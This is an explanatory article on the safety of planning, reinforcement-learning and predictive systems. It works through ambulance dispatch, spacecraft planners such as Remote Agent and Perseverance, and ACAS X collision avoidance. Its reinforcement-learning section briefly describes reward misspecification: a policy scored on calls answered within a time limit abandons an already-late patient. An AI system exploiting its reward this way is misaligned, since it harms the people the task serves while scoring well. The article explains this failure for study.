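# Safety risks of planning, reinforcement learning and narrow predictive systems

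## Planning, reinforcement learning and narrow prediction: what they are and where they are used

Planning, reinforcement learning and narrow predictive systems are artificial intelligence systems that make or inform decisions without generating text. A planning system uses a model of the effects of actions to choose a sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing them, that meets a goal within constraints. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system, by trial and error or from records of past actions, to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. A narrow predictive system estimates one defined outcome, such as whether a patient will develop sepsis. All of them predate the language models behind today's chatbots, and they are used in hospitals, tax offices, courts, cars, aircraft and spacecraft, where a mistake can injure people or deprive them of their liberty or income. Many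 of their failures start because what the designers wrote down (a map, a reward, a label) differs from what they wanted.

An ambulance service can use all three kinds of system. A planner can find the quickest route to a patient, reinforcement learning can produce a rule for deciding which ambulance to send, and a predictive model can estimate how many calls will come tonight.

### Planning: a route on a map

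To plan a route, a programmer describes the town as a set of states, one for each junction where the ambulance could be. An action changes the state. For example, driving down Mill Street moves the ambulance from one end to the other. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before anyone can take it, and a cost, which here is the driving time. To drive down Mill Street, the ambulance must be at the right end and the street must be open. The goal is the junction outside the patient's house. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to the goal and meets every precondition along the way.

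A planning program finds a plan by searching. Suppose an ambulance station is 2 minutes from a bridge and 3 minutes from a ring road, and the patient is another 6 minutes away by the bridge or 3 minutes by the ring road. The program always extends the quickest partial route it has. It starts with the bridge and records a total of 8 minutes to the patient, then tries the ring road and records 6. No partial route under 6 minutes remains, so 6 minutes is the best possible answer, provided that no driving time is negative and the listed times are right.

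The same scheme also covers problems without a map. A state can be a list of statements that are each true or false, such as "the camera is on", "the battery is full" and "the antenna points at Earth". Twenty such statements allow about a million states and forty allow about a trillion, so planners for large problems need rules of thumb that steer the search towards promising states.

A planner's typical weak point is a wrong model or a wrong cost. If an ambulance with its siren on needs only 2 minutes beyond the bridge instead of 6, the bridge route takes 4 minutes, but the search will still return the ring road, with a valid proof that it is optimal for the listed times. *Beyond Heuristics and Commercial Navigation* (Abid, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) measured such errors by comparing ambulance trips from 2020 and 2021 in Skåne, southern Sweden, with Google Maps estimates for the same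 areas, weekdays and hours. Emergency trips took about 54% of the estimated time, urgent trips about 70% and routine trips about 87%. Experts planning stroke care in the region had assumed that ambulances are 5% faster than cars. For emergency trips, estimates based on that assumption were off by 24.5 minutes on average, compared with 5.6 minutes for the study's own model, which was trained on past trips.

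The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the team had only area names and had to query Google Maps years after the trips. The harm from such an error depends on the decision. If every time on the map is too long by the same factor, a dispatcher can still use the map to find the fastest route. But the error can cause harm when the dispatcher compares the estimate with something outside the map, such as a helicopter's flight time or a treatment that must start within the hour.

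### Decisions under uncertainty: the Markov decision process

The result of sending an ambulance is harder to predict than the result of driving down a street, because nobody knows where the next call will come from. The standard description of such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The transition probabilities are the chances of reaching each next state after a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so anything from the past that matters must be part of the state.

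The solution to an MDP is a policy: a rule that names an action for every state. A fixed sequence of actions would not do, since the right second move depends on what happens after the first. The Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, describes the best policy:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

Here *s* is the present state and *V(s)* is its value, the total reward to expect from now on if every choice is the best one. *R(s,a)* is the immediate reward for taking action *a*. *P(s′ | s,a)* is the probability that the next state will be *s′*, so the sum is the average value of the next state, weighted by probability. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The maximum selects the action that makes the whole bracket largest. Designers who count costs instead of rewards use a minimum.

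Hua and Zaman (2020), in *Optimal Dispatch in Emergency Service System via Reinforcement Learning*, model ambulance dispatch this way. The state is the zone of the current call and which ambulances are busy. The actions are the idle ambulances, and the penalty for each dispatch is the response time. They leave out the discount factor and minimise the long-run mean response time, which is easier to interpret than a discounted sum.

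Their benchmark is the rule that dispatchers mostly follow in practice, which is to send the nearest free ambulance. An invented example shows how that rule can go wrong. Ambulance A is 4 minutes from a caller and ambulance B is 6 minutes away. A can also reach a northern suburb in 5 minutes, while B would take 15. There is a 30% chance that the next call will come from that suburb while the first ambulance is still busy. For any other call, the two are equally good. Sending A saves 2 minutes now but adds 0.3 × 10 = 3 minutes to the expected response time for the next call, so sending B is better by one minute.

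Policy iteration is one exact method for a whole region. The program starts from any policy and solves the Bellman equations for the value of each state under it. It then switches each state to the action with the lowest sum of immediate and expected later penalties, and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing. The number of equations can make this impractical. With 30 zones and 15 ambulances, Hua and Zaman's first formulation has 1,015,808 equations. They cut the number to 32,768 by assigning values to the states just after a dispatch, when the location of the call no longer matters. They then estimated the values from simulated calls instead of solving for them.

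### Reinforcement learning: a dispatch policy from reward

The Bellman equation contains the transition probabilities, and often nobody has them. RL replaces the weighted average over all possible next states with the next state that in fact occurred. In Q-learning, a standard method, the program keeps an estimate *Q(s,a)* for the value of each action in each state and corrects it after every step:

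$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \Big[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \Big]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which combines the reward *r* just received with the best estimate available in the new state *s′*. The learning rate *α* sets how much of this difference the program adds to the old estimate. Over many steps, the estimates approach the values the Bellman equation would have given, provided the program keeps trying every action in every state. This process is called exploration, and where it takes place matters a great deal for safety.

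A bad dispatch in a simulator harms nobody. Hua and Zaman ran 200,000 simulated steps in each of 25 rounds, for an imaginary region, and their policy beat the nearest-ambulance rule by about three seconds on average. But any errors in the simulator carry over to the policy. Their simulator draws how long an ambulance is busy without regard to the length of the drive, reasoning that driving is usually a small part of a job. In Skåne, where emergency trips averaged 29 minutes, a simulator with that assumption would make sending a distant ambulance look better than it is, because it would ignore how much longer the ambulance is away.

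Learning in the real world avoids the simulator's errors but means experimenting on real patients, some of whom would get an ambulance chosen only to test the outcome. A third option, offline RL, learns from records of past decisions and needs no experiments. However, the records show only the outcomes of what people did. If dispatchers nearly always sent the nearest vehicle, the data contain almost no information about what happens when they send another one. When they did send another one, they may have had a reason that was never recorded, such as the caller's tone of voice.

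A policy can also be learned by imitation, without a reward. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer (2025), in *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services*, computed the best dispatches as if all calls were known in advance, then trained a model to imitate them using only the information a dispatcher would have at the time. In a case study with San Francisco's 911 data, mean response time fell by up to 30%. Comparing this result with Hua and Zaman's three seconds reveals little about the merits of imitation and RL, because the San Francisco policy also chooses where ambulances wait between jobs, and the towns, fleets and benchmarks differ.

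The examples used for imitation come from near-perfect play, so they contain few of the situations that follow a mistake. The trained policy will make mistakes, and it will have had little training for what comes next. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer therefore added situations that arise under worse policies to the training data, which could improve the results further.

The typical weak points of RL are a wrong training environment, as with the drive times above, and a wrong reward. For example, a policy that minimises mean response time can leave a remote village waiting longer. Hua and Zaman mention earlier work that added constraints for fairness between areas to address problems like this. Another common target is the share of calls answered within a fixed time limit. Once a call has passed the limit, further delay doesn't change that share, so the policy that scores best may leave the patient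 waiting and send the ambulance to someone it can still reach on time. Researchers use the term reward misspecification for cases where a reward function gives a high score to behaviour its designers did not want. More training does not fix the problem, because a better optimiser finds such behaviour more reliably.

### Prediction: labels, scores and errors

A narrow predictive system learns from labelled data, which are past cases where both the inputs and the outcome are known. Training adjusts the model until its outputs closely match those outcomes. A model can do this by memorising the cases, so a close match proves little about how well it will predict new ones. Developers therefore measure its errors on a test set held out from training.

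Fass and Ziou (2026), in *Daily Emergency Call Volume Forecasting using Univariate and Multivariate TimeGPT*, forecast the number of emergency calls a day in two regions of Quebec. Daily calls ranged from 179 to 469 and averaged 273. They trained on the years 2012 to 2015, chose settings on 2016 and tested on 2017. A random split would have let the models train on days after the ones they had to forecast. Using past call counts alone to forecast one day ahead, a classical statistical model was off by 19 calls on average. Averaging the last seven days was off by 25, and so was TimeGPT, a large model that its developers had trained on about 100 billion observations from many fields.

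Fass and Ziou ran the test only on ordinary days. The 76 holidays in their data had more calls on average (291 versus 272) and about twice the variance. The measured error therefore does not show how accurate the forecast would be on New Year's Eve, when a service may need it most.

Many predictive systems answer a yes-or-no question instead. Take an invented model that estimates, from the first minute of a call, whether the patient is in cardiac arrest. Its output is a score, say 0.3. The score is calibrated if, among all calls that score 0.3, about 30% turn out to be cardiac arrests. To act on it, the service sets a threshold and flags every call above it. On 1,000 test calls the counts might look like this:

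| | Cardiac arrest | No cardiac arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 870 | 880 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the system flags: 40 of 50, or 80%. The remaining 20% are the false negative rate.
- The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags: 80 of 950, or 8.4%.
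- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome: 40 of 120, or 33%.

The model's accuracy, the share of calls it sorts correctly, is 91%. A model that flagged nobody would reach 95%, so accuracy is a poor guide when the outcome is rare.

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more missed arrests, and someone has to judge how the two harms compare, because the data alone can't settle it. Suppose a missed arrest does nine times the harm of a false alarm. Flagging a call that has probability *p* of being an arrest then has an expected harm of 1 − *p*, and not flagging it has an expected harm of 9*p*, so flagging is better whenever *p* exceeds 0.1. This works only if the model's scores are calibrated. If the model doubles every probability, a threshold of 0.1 flags calls whose true probability is as low as 5%.

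Prediction typically goes wrong because of the label or the population. Suppose the training data record the code the dispatcher chose during the call rather than what the crew found on arrival. The code is then a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters, and the model will learn to repeat the dispatchers' mistakes. Testing on held-out data will not reveal this, because the labels there have the same fault. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang and Barocas, 2025) points to several known cases in which predictive systems disappointed because their developers had trained them for a task slightly different from the intended one.

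Suppose the same model were used in a town with a younger population, where 10 calls in 1,000 are cardiac arrests instead of 50. With the same sensitivity and false positive rate, it would flag 8 true cases and about 83 false ones per 1,000 calls, and its positive predictive value would drop from 33% to 9%. Dispatchers may well start ignoring the alarms if ten in eleven are false.

This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the data or conditions a system was built on and those it is used in. The outcome can become rarer, as here. The inputs can change, as when a heatwave brings a different mix of callers. The meaning of the inputs can also change. If dispatchers start asking a new opening question, the same answer from a caller may no longer point to the same illness. Distribution shift also affects planning and RL, as when roads close or a simulator does not match the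 town.

### Language models and mixed systems

Developers first train a language model only to predict missing or following words in a very large body of text. The right answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label it, and the resulting model can serve many purposes. Wang and Barocas consider this lack of a specific task the main difference from predictive systems, and it makes testing much harder. Developers then adapt the model by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers. They also commonly apply RL from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the model's reward reflects their preferences, and use RL on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check.

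Language models can therefore have the reward problems of RL. The other categories overlap too. TimeGPT forecasts numbers with the transformer architecture that language models use, and some driving systems contain large multimodal models, which are trained on images as well as text. The ambulance examples also combine different kinds of system. The Skåne model predicts travel times that a planner could minimise, and Rautenstrauß and Schiffer's policy is a learned model that sets the terms of an optimisation problem. In a combined system, an error in one part reaches the next as an ordinary input, with nothing to mark it as wrong.

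### Where such systems are in use

The most complete official list of AI uses is the inventory that United States federal agencies must report each year. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 3,611. That total covers all kinds of AI, including chatbots, so it does not show how many uses involve planning, RL or prediction. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, found that nearly 60% of the uses with information on their stage had not moved beyond the pilot stage. Some of the inventory's growth also reflects changes in reporting. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA went from 18 entries to 425 mainly because it changed what it reported.

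The entries do show how much agencies use AI in decisions about people. According to Brookings, the Department of Veterans Affairs lists 166 uses in health and medical services, and the Department of Health and Human Services lists 89. The Department of Justice lists 170 uses in law enforcement, and Homeland Security lists 86. At the Social Security Administration, 17 uses, about half its list, support public services and benefits processing.

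Government agencies use predictive systems to help choose which cases to investigate. FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026) describes the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes. It handles 4 to 5 million claims a day, has roughly 500 fraud investigators, and runs about 250 models daily to flag suspicious bills. The small number of investigators limits where the threshold for flagging a bill can be set, and they would waste much of their time if few of the flagged bills were fraudulent (a low positive predictive value). The tax service also uses machine learning to rank returns for audit.

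Agencies marked 445 uses as high-impact, which triggers extra requirements such as testing before deployment and a way for people to appeal. The label applies when the AI output is the "principal basis" for a decision. This test is a poor fit for predictive systems, because most of them produce a score for an official who then decides. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether a use meets the test. Brookings found 32 uses that had lost their high-risk status between 2024 and 2025, including nine in law enforcement at the Department of Justice. Agencies cited the "principal basis" test in more than half of the 32 cases. Among the high-impact uses already in operation, over 85% lacked some of the required information about risk.

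The technique alone is a poor guide to the stakes. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) allows agencies to report everyday uses collectively, such as scheduling meetings and planning routes with map applications, unless the particular use is high-impact.

The inventory does not cover the Department of Defense, the use of AI within the intelligence community, or private lenders, carmakers, airlines and power companies. Wang and Barocas note that credit scoring, hiring and housing tools have long been regulated as predictive systems. Much of the detailed evidence on cars, aircraft and industrial plants comes from accident investigations and from papers by the engineers who built the systems.

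## Planners that run spacecraft: Deep Space 1 and Perseverance

NASA engineers have published detailed accounts of two planning systems that controlled spacecraft far from Earth. Remote Agent ran Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology, during one week in May 1999. The On Board Planner has scheduled the work of the Perseverance rover on Mars since October 2023. Remote Agent stopped working within a day because of a fault in the software that carried out the plan, though the plan was sound.

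### Remote Agent

Ground staff usually command a spacecraft with a long list of timed instructions, but Remote Agent accepted goals instead. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), the development team's report, gives the two goals for the flight: spend an hour a day working out the probe's orbit, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. Three programs turned such goals into commands.

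The planner and scheduler started with an incomplete plan and added tasks until the plan met the goals. For example, the probe had to photograph asteroids to work out its orbit. The planner's model included the rule that the camera must point at an asteroid to photograph it, so the planner added a turn if the probe was facing elsewhere. When the planner reached a dead end, it undid its latest choice and tried another, which is called backtracking.

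The executive broke each task into commands, sent them, and checked that their effects lasted. If the plan required a device to be on and the device shut off, the executive turned it back on.

The fault diagnosis program, Livingstone, had a model of how each part behaves when it works and when it fails. It searched for combinations of working and broken parts that were consistent with the sensor readings. In one simulated fault, the probe's heading was off because a thruster valve had stuck shut. Livingstone could narrow the fault to two valves but could not determine which had stuck. It recommended a change of control mode that would help in either case.

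As a safeguard, either the ground team or the probe's conventional fault protection software could disable Remote Agent completely with a single command.

### The deadlock

Remote Agent took control on Monday, 17 May 1999, shortly after 11 a.m. in California. Around 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not shut down the ion engine on schedule. The probe was healthy and the software was still running, but its executive had stopped carrying out the plan. The team collected what information it could and ended the experiment with about 70% of its objectives achieved.

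The executive ran many tasks concurrently, and two of them were now waiting for each other. Call them A and B. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, reproduce the faulty code. In simplified form, task A did this:

```
repeat forever:
    if B has not signalled since the last check:
        sleep until B signals
    record how many times B has signalled
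    signal B
```

A signal wakes only a task that is already asleep. The check on the second line should keep A from sleeping through a signal that arrived while it was busy. It usually works, but this sequence defeats it:

1. A checks the count and finds no new signal from B.
2. Before A falls asleep, the processor switches to B, and B sends its signal. A is still awake, so the signal has no effect.
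3. A resumes where it left off, after the check, and goes to sleep.
4. B waits for A's next signal, which A will send only after B has woken it.

Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which task acts first. The resulting standstill is a deadlock. The standard fix is to put the check and the sleep inside a critical section, a stretch of code during which the processor may not switch to another task.

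The error was rare because B's signal had to fall into the tiny gap between the check and the sleep. A signal before the check changed the count, and a signal after A had fallen asleep woke it. Testers could not control when the processor switched tasks, and the timing also varied with whatever else was running. More than 300 hours of system-level testing never produced the deadlock, so many more hours of the same tests might not have either.

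The team found the cause by Tuesday afternoon and wrote a patch, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because it had been tested little and the deadlock was unlikely to recur in the six-hour run planned for Friday. The development team had made similar choices before the flight, when its review board rejected six of the last ten proposed changes to the code. Every fix altered software that had already been through several rounds of tests, so it was often safer to leave a known bug in place and choose a scenario that would not trigger it.

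Friday's run completed the remaining objectives, though with a new fault. A message about the ion engine got lost between the flight software and Remote Agent, which then had a wrong estimate of the engine's state. The wrong estimate happened to do no harm. Bernard and colleagues had not found the cause of the fault when they wrote their report.

### Model checking with SPIN

A model checker explores every state that a model of a program can reach, under every order in which concurrent tasks can take turns, so it is well suited to finding errors that depend on rare timing. If it reaches a state that breaks a stated rule, it returns the steps that led there.

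Havelund's group at NASA's Ames Research Center had applied the model checker SPIN to part of the executive in April and May 1997, two years before the flight. That part kept tasks from interfering with each other, for example when one tried to turn on the camera and another tried to turn it off. A task had to lock a property such as "camera on" before making it true. The group checked two rules. A task must release all its locks before it ends, and if a locked property becomes false on board, every task that relies on it must stop.

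Turning the program's roughly 3,000 lines into a 500-line model took about 12 person-weeks, and the checking took about one more week. Each search covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states and finished within 20 seconds. The group found five errors, four of which came from tasks interleaving in unexpected ways. In one of the four, a monitoring task checked for new events, found none, and missed one that arrived just before it went to sleep. The group suggested a critical section to fix this error, which had exactly the same form as the later deadlock.

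The same mistake still reached space because programmers wrote the faulty flight code after the study had ended, in a subsystem the study had not covered. The group had set out to evaluate the method and lacked the resources to check the whole executive.

After the deadlock, the group tried to find the bug without being told where it was. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others built a model of those lines, and SPIN found the deadlock before the weekend was over. This shows a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion. It is weaker evidence that the group would have found the error without a hint, because members recognised the pattern from 1997 and knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive.

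A program can still contain errors when a search finds none. The group simplified the program by hand and modelled only a few tasks, and it did not prove that the simplified version kept all the errors of the original. Proofs about the advice that collision-avoidance systems give pilots likewise apply to a model of the aircraft and its surroundings.

### How far the 1999 flight vindicates the planner

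The planner's search worked in flight. While making the first plan, it backtracked much more than it had in a ground test the day before, which worried the team. The list of asteroids on board differed from the one on the ground, so the planner was correctly solving a slightly different problem. Both faults that week occurred in the software around the planner. Bernard and colleagues admit that they focused their formal tests on the models of the spacecraft and tested the underlying programs only as a side effect. They recommend formal methods for those programs because their code stays the same from mission to mission, so several missions can share the cost.

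But on the ground, the planner had accounted for 233 of the project's 580 problem reports, compared with 100 for the executive. In the last four months before the flight, testers found many cases in which the planner's search "thrashed", meaning it kept backtracking until its time ran out. Earlier tests had used turn times of at most 20 minutes for the probe, but some turns took over an hour. The managers had also cut the experiment from six days to two, which removed the slack between activities. One failure depended on a combination of three values, and the automatic tests had covered only combinations of two.

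The team therefore designed the two-day scenario to avoid the combinations that caused thrashing. The planner might have to make a new plan at any of the scenario's 172,800 seconds. The team worked out where the shape of the plan would change and ran 88 tests around those points. The results implied that the planner would find no plan at about 0.5% of start times, and the team prepared a procedure for that case.

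The planner's good record in flight thus covers a few plans in a scenario that its developers had arranged to suit it. One such mission can show that a sound plan does not protect a spacecraft from faults in the executive, the software that carries out the plan, but it provides very little evidence about whether planners or executives fail more often.

### The planner on Perseverance

For more than two years after landing in February 2021, Perseverance followed lists of activities with fixed start times. Operators could not predict exactly how long a drive would take or how cold a motor would be, so they left wide margins. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines) cites a study of the older rover Curiosity in which activities took 28% less time than allotted on average. Under such a schedule, a rover that finishes an activity early sits idle until the next start time.

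The On Board Planner took over on 5 October 2023, according to *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026). Operators now send up to 100 activities with priorities, permitted times and constraints, such as a minimum battery charge or a rule that photographs must follow a drive. The planner schedules the activities in order of priority, placing each one where it satisfies the constraints. It is a greedy algorithm, so it never changes an earlier placement.

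This can produce a worse schedule than necessary. Suppose a top-priority drive could start at 10:00 or 14:00, but a lower-priority photograph is possible only at 10:00. If the planner schedules the drive for 10:00, it will leave out the photograph, even though starting the drive at 14:00 would have made room for both.

The planner finds a valid start time for each activity by keeping a timeline for each resource. The battery timeline, for example, forecasts the charge over the coming hours. Each new activity lowers the forecast, and the planner accepts only start times that keep the charge above the minimum. The rover uses more power when awake than it generates, so the planner also schedules naps. Many motors and instruments also need heating before use, which takes longer on cold mornings.

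The developers gave up backtracking because the rover's 133 MHz processor has to run other critical software at the same time. They wanted each planning run to take less than an estimated 30 seconds. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, describe a proof that the planner always finishes because every part of the algorithm does a bounded amount of work. The proof rules out the endless searching that had troubled Remote Agent's developers, but it does not show that the resulting schedules are good or safe.

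A second program, the plan controller, adjusts the schedule during the day. It can start the next activity sooner if a drive ends early, or wait if a motor is still too cold. Larger deviations, such as a failed activity, make the planner compute a new schedule. The planner is not allowed to add activities that start within the next short period, called the commit window, because their start times could pass before the new schedule was ready.

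### Tests and operating record

This flexibility makes testing hard, because small differences in temperature or timing can lead to different schedules. The engineers divided the planner's behaviour into separate capabilities and tested each one, mostly in a software simulation of the rover. Parjan and Gaines report that the campaign for the first release covered 154 requirements in 32 groups of tests. In one test, an engineer forced an activity to fail and confirmed that the planner dropped the activity that depended on its success but kept the later ones.

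The campaign found 57 anomalies, and the team resolved each with a software fix or a workaround. Several of the critical anomalies involved heating, where the planner has to work with the rover's complicated temperature controls. Reich and Chien later gave somewhat different totals: 139 requirements and software guidance items, 35 verification activities and 59 problem reports. The two counts may not cover the same releases or categories.

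The team also converted real plans from the rover's first 600 Martian days and ran them with the planner in control, instead of running a formal campaign of randomised tests. Three short trials on Mars followed between May and July 2023. The team could introduce the planner gradually only because the rover already had a working method of operation. A planner needed for the landing could not have been tried out this way, and Reich and Chien note that randomised testing would then have been critical.

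By February 2025 the team had recorded six anomalies in flight. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, counts 384 plans and 10,688 runs of the scheduler over 656 Martian days up to 25 September 2025. In that time the rover went back to fixed schedules only when the Sun came between Earth and Mars. The summary of a later talk under the same title, Chien (2026), gives totals of over 400 plans and more than 700 Martian days by December 2025, with an average of 16 schedule revisions a day.

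The gain in output is modest. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover’s* (2026) puts the increase in scientific productivity at more than 10%. Although the detailed operating figures come from the people who built the planner, two years of daily use are much stronger evidence of reliability than Remote Agent's few days. But this planner is simpler, so its record provides little evidence of how a backtracking search would have performed.

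### The drives of December 2025

Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December along routes that a generative model had proposed. Human planners normally study the terrain and set waypoints, positions that the rover must reach in turn, at most about 100 metres apart. For these drives, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used Claude, an Anthropic model that can process images and text, for this work. Claude identified boulders, sand ripples and other hazards in orbital images and slope data. *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Claude wrote the waypoints in the same command language that human drivers use.

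Before sending the commands, the engineers tested them on a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* reports that this checked over 500,000 telemetry variables for compatibility with the flight software. Particle News' *Perseverance Completes First AI-Planned Mars Drives Using Claude* adds that engineers reviewed the commands and adjusted them slightly, but this is an aggregator's summary. On Mars, the rover's own driving software made the last check, examining the ground ahead and choosing between possible paths. According to Jalopnik's *Mars Rover Can't Escape AI Even On A Whole Separate Planet*, the rover departed slightly from the proposed route.

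These checks catch different errors. A simulation can catch a command that the rover cannot execute, but it can reveal a hazard only if the simulated terrain includes it. The driving software can detect rocks that are invisible from orbit. Soft sand is harder to recognise in advance, and it permanently trapped the rover Spirit in 2009.

The On Board Planner revises its schedule many times a day, and a radio signal takes between 4 and 24 minutes to reach Earth, so nobody can approve each revision. Its developers had to establish beforehand that the planner would behave acceptably in almost any situation. For the December drives, the engineers only had to check two particular routes, and they had time to do it. That was much easier, and it allowed them to use a model whose general reliability as a route planner nobody had established. Engineers estimate that the method could halve the time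 spent on planning routes. The saving will depend on how often proposed routes need correction, and two drives are too few to show that.

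## Aircraft collision avoidance: ACAS X

ACAS X is a family of systems that detect an impending mid-air collision and recommend a manoeuvre to avoid it. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory developed its logic for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a successor to TCAS II, which large passenger and cargo aircraft carry today. The developers compute the best advice for each situation beforehand and store it in a table, so the aircraft only has to look it up, whereas the planners on Deep Space 1 and Perseverance worked out their plans during their missions.

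TCAS II is a rule-based system that extends both flight paths in straight lines and issues an alert if the aircraft would soon pass too close to each other. To choose between advisories such as "Climb" and "Descend", it assumes that the pilot responds after 5 seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of *g*. Over the years, engineers added many more rules to handle noisy sensors and pilots who react differently. According to *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), a Lincoln Laboratory report, the justification for some of these rules has been lost.

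Pilots do not always behave as the rules assume. In 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew descended because an air traffic controller had instructed them to, and the aircraft collided. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) says that TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its advice to the crew that followed it. Engineers later added a rule for this, but the developers of ACAS X wanted a design that allowed for uncertainty in how pilots respond from the start.

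### Collision avoidance as a Markov decision process

ACAS X treats an encounter as a Markov decision process. The states describe the positions and velocities of the two aircraft, and an adequate model may need as many as 10 million states. The actions are to issue one of the possible advisories or none. The transition probabilities cover the uncertain movement of the aircraft and the pilot's response. A near collision carries a large penalty and an advisory a small one, with extra penalties for reversing an advisory or demanding a steeper climb or descent.

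The developers solve the problem with dynamic programming. The program starts at the moment of a possible collision, where the cost of each state is known, and works backwards one time step at a time. For each earlier state, it applies the Bellman equation, with costs instead of rewards, and records the advisory with the lowest cost. The 2012 version took about 10 minutes to run on an ordinary computer and produced a table of about 300 MB. Every second during flight, the system estimates how likely each state is from imperfect sensor data and uses the table to select an advisory.

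*ACAS X*, a page from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, describes this as machine learning. The term is imprecise, because dynamic programming calculates the table from a model of the encounter rather than learning it from examples.

### A toy case

An invented example with two altitudes and two time steps shows how the costs determine when the system issues an alert. The aircraft is at the same altitude as an intruder that will pass in two steps. In each step without an alert, the aircraft has a 50% chance of drifting to the safe altitude. With an alert, the chance is 90% rather than 100%, because pilots sometimes respond late or not at all. Once at the safe altitude, the aircraft stays there. Each alert costs 1 and a collision costs *C*.

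With one step left, the expected cost is 0.5*C* without an alert and 1 + 0.1*C* with one. If *V* is the lower of these, the expected cost with two steps left is 0.5*V* without an alert and 1 + 0.1*V* with one.

| Collision cost *C* | One step left: no alert / alert | Two steps left: no alert / alert | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 / 1.2 | 0.5 / 1.1 | Never alert |
| 10 | 5 / 2 | 1 / 1.2 | Wait one step, then alert if still at the intruder's altitude |
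| 100 | 50 / 11 | 5.5 / 2.1 | Alert at once, and again if needed |

The best policy changes when *C* passes 2.5 and again when it passes 15. Never alerting leads to a collision 25% of the time. Waiting one step cuts this to 5%, with an average of 0.5 alerts per encounter. Alerting at once cuts it to 1%, but with an average of 1.1 alerts. When the designers set the costs, they have to judge whether the lower risk is worth the extra alerts, as they would when setting the threshold of a predictive model.

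The result also depends on the pilot model. If an alert gets the aircraft to the safe altitude only 60% of the time, waiting one step leads to a collision in 20% of cases instead of 5%. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer found the same weakness in earlier versions of the logic, which assumed that pilots respond to every alert in a fixed way. They extended the method to handle uncertain responses. The ACAS X model covers a wide range of response delays.

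Waiting can be the best choice in more realistic models too. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, the optimised logic may briefly delay an alert to see which ends up higher. The delay avoids some needless alerts and some advisories that the system would have to reverse. It surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years, because TCAS has no such delay.

### Measuring safety against TCAS II

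Near collisions are too rare in recorded flights for a reliable estimate of the risk. Lincoln Laboratory therefore used radar data to build a statistical model of US air traffic, called an encounter model, which can generate large numbers of simulated encounters. The team also replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert, simulated specific procedures such as parallel landings, and ran stress tests with unlikely but difficult situations.

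The main measure of safety is the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Kochenderfer and colleagues report a ratio of 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X. For every 1,000 near collisions without a system, there would be about 90 with TCAS and 48 with ACAS X. They call this a 47% reduction in risk, but elsewhere in the paper they claim a 54% improvement in safety. The 54% figure appears to be a mistake, since the ratio for ACAS X is 54% of the ratio for TCAS.

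ACAS X also issued 40% fewer alerts overall. When aircraft deliberately passed 500 feet apart vertically, which is legal and common in good visibility, alerts fell from 42,079 to 18,598. But during approaches to parallel runways they rose from 7,580 to 10,363. The table was not optimised for these approaches, because the developers had left them out of the model used for optimisation as rarely dangerous unless someone makes a mistake.

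The team had adjusted the logic over six rounds, checking it against the same kinds of scenarios each time, so the published results may be somewhat optimistic. Later FAA studies showed a different balance between safety and alerts. According to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the studies found that ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, improved safety by 20% and issued 65% fewer alerts compared with TCAS II. Changing the penalties in the logic could cause such a shift, as in the toy case, but so could using a different set of encounters.

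### Proofs about the advisories

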